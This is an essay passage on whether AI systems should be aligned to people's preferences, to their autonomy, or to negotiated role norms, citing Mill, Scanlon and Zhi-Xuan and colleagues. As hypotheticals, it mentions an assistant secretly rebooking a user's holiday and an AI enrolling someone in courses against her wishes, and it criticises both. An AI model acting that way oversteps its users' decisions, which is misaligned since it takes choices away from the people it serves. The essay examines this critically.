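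An AI that aims at informed preferences would avoid many mistakes, and everyone in this debate can accept some of the corrections to people's preferences, such as removing false beliefs. But defenders of preference satisfaction can't maintain that preferences alone make outcomes worth pursuing.

### Leaving the last word to the person

The strongest reason to follow people's preferences may be distrust of anyone who claims to know better. If Ana has heard that coffee will keep her awake and still asks for it, an assistant that brings her tea for her own good is treating her like a child. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's own good is not a sufficient reason to force her to do something. Harsanyi also held that a person's own wants are the final test of what is good for her. People usually know more about their own lives than a developer does, and a developer's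 mistake about what is good for people could affect millions of users.

Critics of preferences need to take this seriously. If Rosa says she doesn't want to study, an AI that enrols her anyway repeats her parents' mistake of deciding for her. The AI could instead tell her about the courses, introduce her to women who took them and keep a place open, and then accept her answer.

Yet the objection to paternalism supports letting people make their own decisions, which is different from maximising the satisfaction of their preferences. Suppose an assistant predicts that Ana would enjoy one holiday more than the one she has picked, and secretly changes the booking. It might satisfy her preferences better, but it would still have taken the decision away from her. Respect for her autonomy is a reason to ask her and do as she says, and it also explains why her preferences matter.

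Respect for autonomy also doesn't always settle which decision to follow when a person's decisions conflict. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Obeying her now would make her earlier decision pointless, but refusing would hold her to one she no longer endorses.

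### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a system should instead aim to follow norms that suit its social role, and that the people it affects should negotiate and agree on those norms. For instance, a self-driving car should obey the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant.

They suggest what this ideal might include. A good assistant doesn't assume it knows what someone wants. When someone faces a hard choice, as Leila did between law and music, the assistant helps her understand the options without favouring either. It recognises that a person's values can take priority over her immediate requests, and it lets those values change without manipulating her. It also considers other people. It might try to talk an angry user out of hurting someone, and it should refuse to help him do it.

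Preferences still matter on this view, because an assistant can't help Ana without learning what she likes. The norms define the assistant's job, and her preferences are evidence about how to do it well. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that RLHF already works somewhat like this, since raters judge answers by standards such as helpfulness. *Positive Alignment* (2026) similarly holds that standards appropriate to a role may sometimes override preferences.

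This handles several of the earlier cases better than maximising satisfaction does. A norm against manipulation protects Bob whichever version of him we ask, and the website shouldn't promote the video of the schoolboy however many people would enjoy it. Alice's case is harder, because a good assistant respects both her values and her latest request. The people who set the norms could agree on something more specific, for example that an assistant will lift such a restriction only after a day's delay. Until they do, the assistant can't work out from the ideal what to order.

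### Whether agreement brings preferences back

If norms get their authority from agreement, and people agree to whatever they prefer, preferences might seem basic after all. Whether they are depends on what makes an agreement fair, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave partly open.

On one account, an agreement is acceptable if everyone gains compared with a fair starting point. But preferences determine what counts as a gain, so the problem of low expectations returns. Suppose a care company negotiates with its staff over an AI that sets their shifts. Carers who have never had regular hours may not ask for them, and may accept a small pay rise in exchange for being on call every day. Both sides gain by their own preferences, though the carers have agreed to a bad deal.

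The other account comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who argued that principles should be ones nobody could reasonably reject. A carer could reasonably reject being on call every day even if she has accepted it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues lean towards this kind of account, which doesn't treat preferences as basic. But "reasonably" is an evaluative word, and people disagree about what is reasonable.

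Consent also differs from preference. Someone who would have chosen a different rule can still agree to one because she thinks it is fair to the others. For example, writers and readers might both accept a rule that lets an AI summarise books but not reproduce them, even if writers would prefer a stricter rule and readers a looser one.

*Position* also rejects preferentism but objects that negotiation can make harmful values seem legitimate. If most of the people negotiating think that girls like Rosa should leave school early, the norms they agree on for an educational AI may reflect that. A minimum standard would prevent this, as would Scanlon's test if we judged that the girls could reasonably object. Either way, somebody has to defend a claim about what girls are owed, which other people's agreement can't establish.

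### When people do not agree

*Against Coercion* (2026) argues that even the experts, whether moral philosophers, psychologists, lawyers or medical ethicists, would not all agree on any one list of values. It proposes a social contract instead. People who disagree about values can still agree on rules. For example, a Catholic and a utilitarian may both want an assistant to keep medical records private, though for different reasons.

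Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer several replies to the worry that people won't agree on norms either. When a system barely affects anyone but its user, people can have different systems. Where negotiation would be too slow or expensive, designers can work out what the parties would agree to. And norms for one kind of system should be easier to agree on than the ranking of every possible outcome that adding up preferences would require.

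The last of these seems right, and it is an advantage over adding up everyone's utilities. Hypothetical agreement is less reassuring, because whoever predicts what people would agree to must model what they want and would concede, and must choose between the accounts of fairness. A company that did this for its own product could easily conclude that everyone would have agreed to whatever suited the company.

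Separate systems are a good answer for personal assistants, but not for a system whose effects nobody can avoid. Dale and Saad similarly suggest that there may be nothing wrong with aligning an assistant with your preferences if it can significantly affect only you. But they think a system that could shape humanity's whole future shouldn't depend on any one person's preferences. For systems with serious effects on others, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues admit that disagreement could lead to conflict or exploitation, but hope the parties will at least negotiate minimal safety standards. Someone would still have to decide who counts as a party. Young children, animals and people not yet born can't negotiate, so others would have to speak for them, which they could do only by relying on a view of what is good for them.
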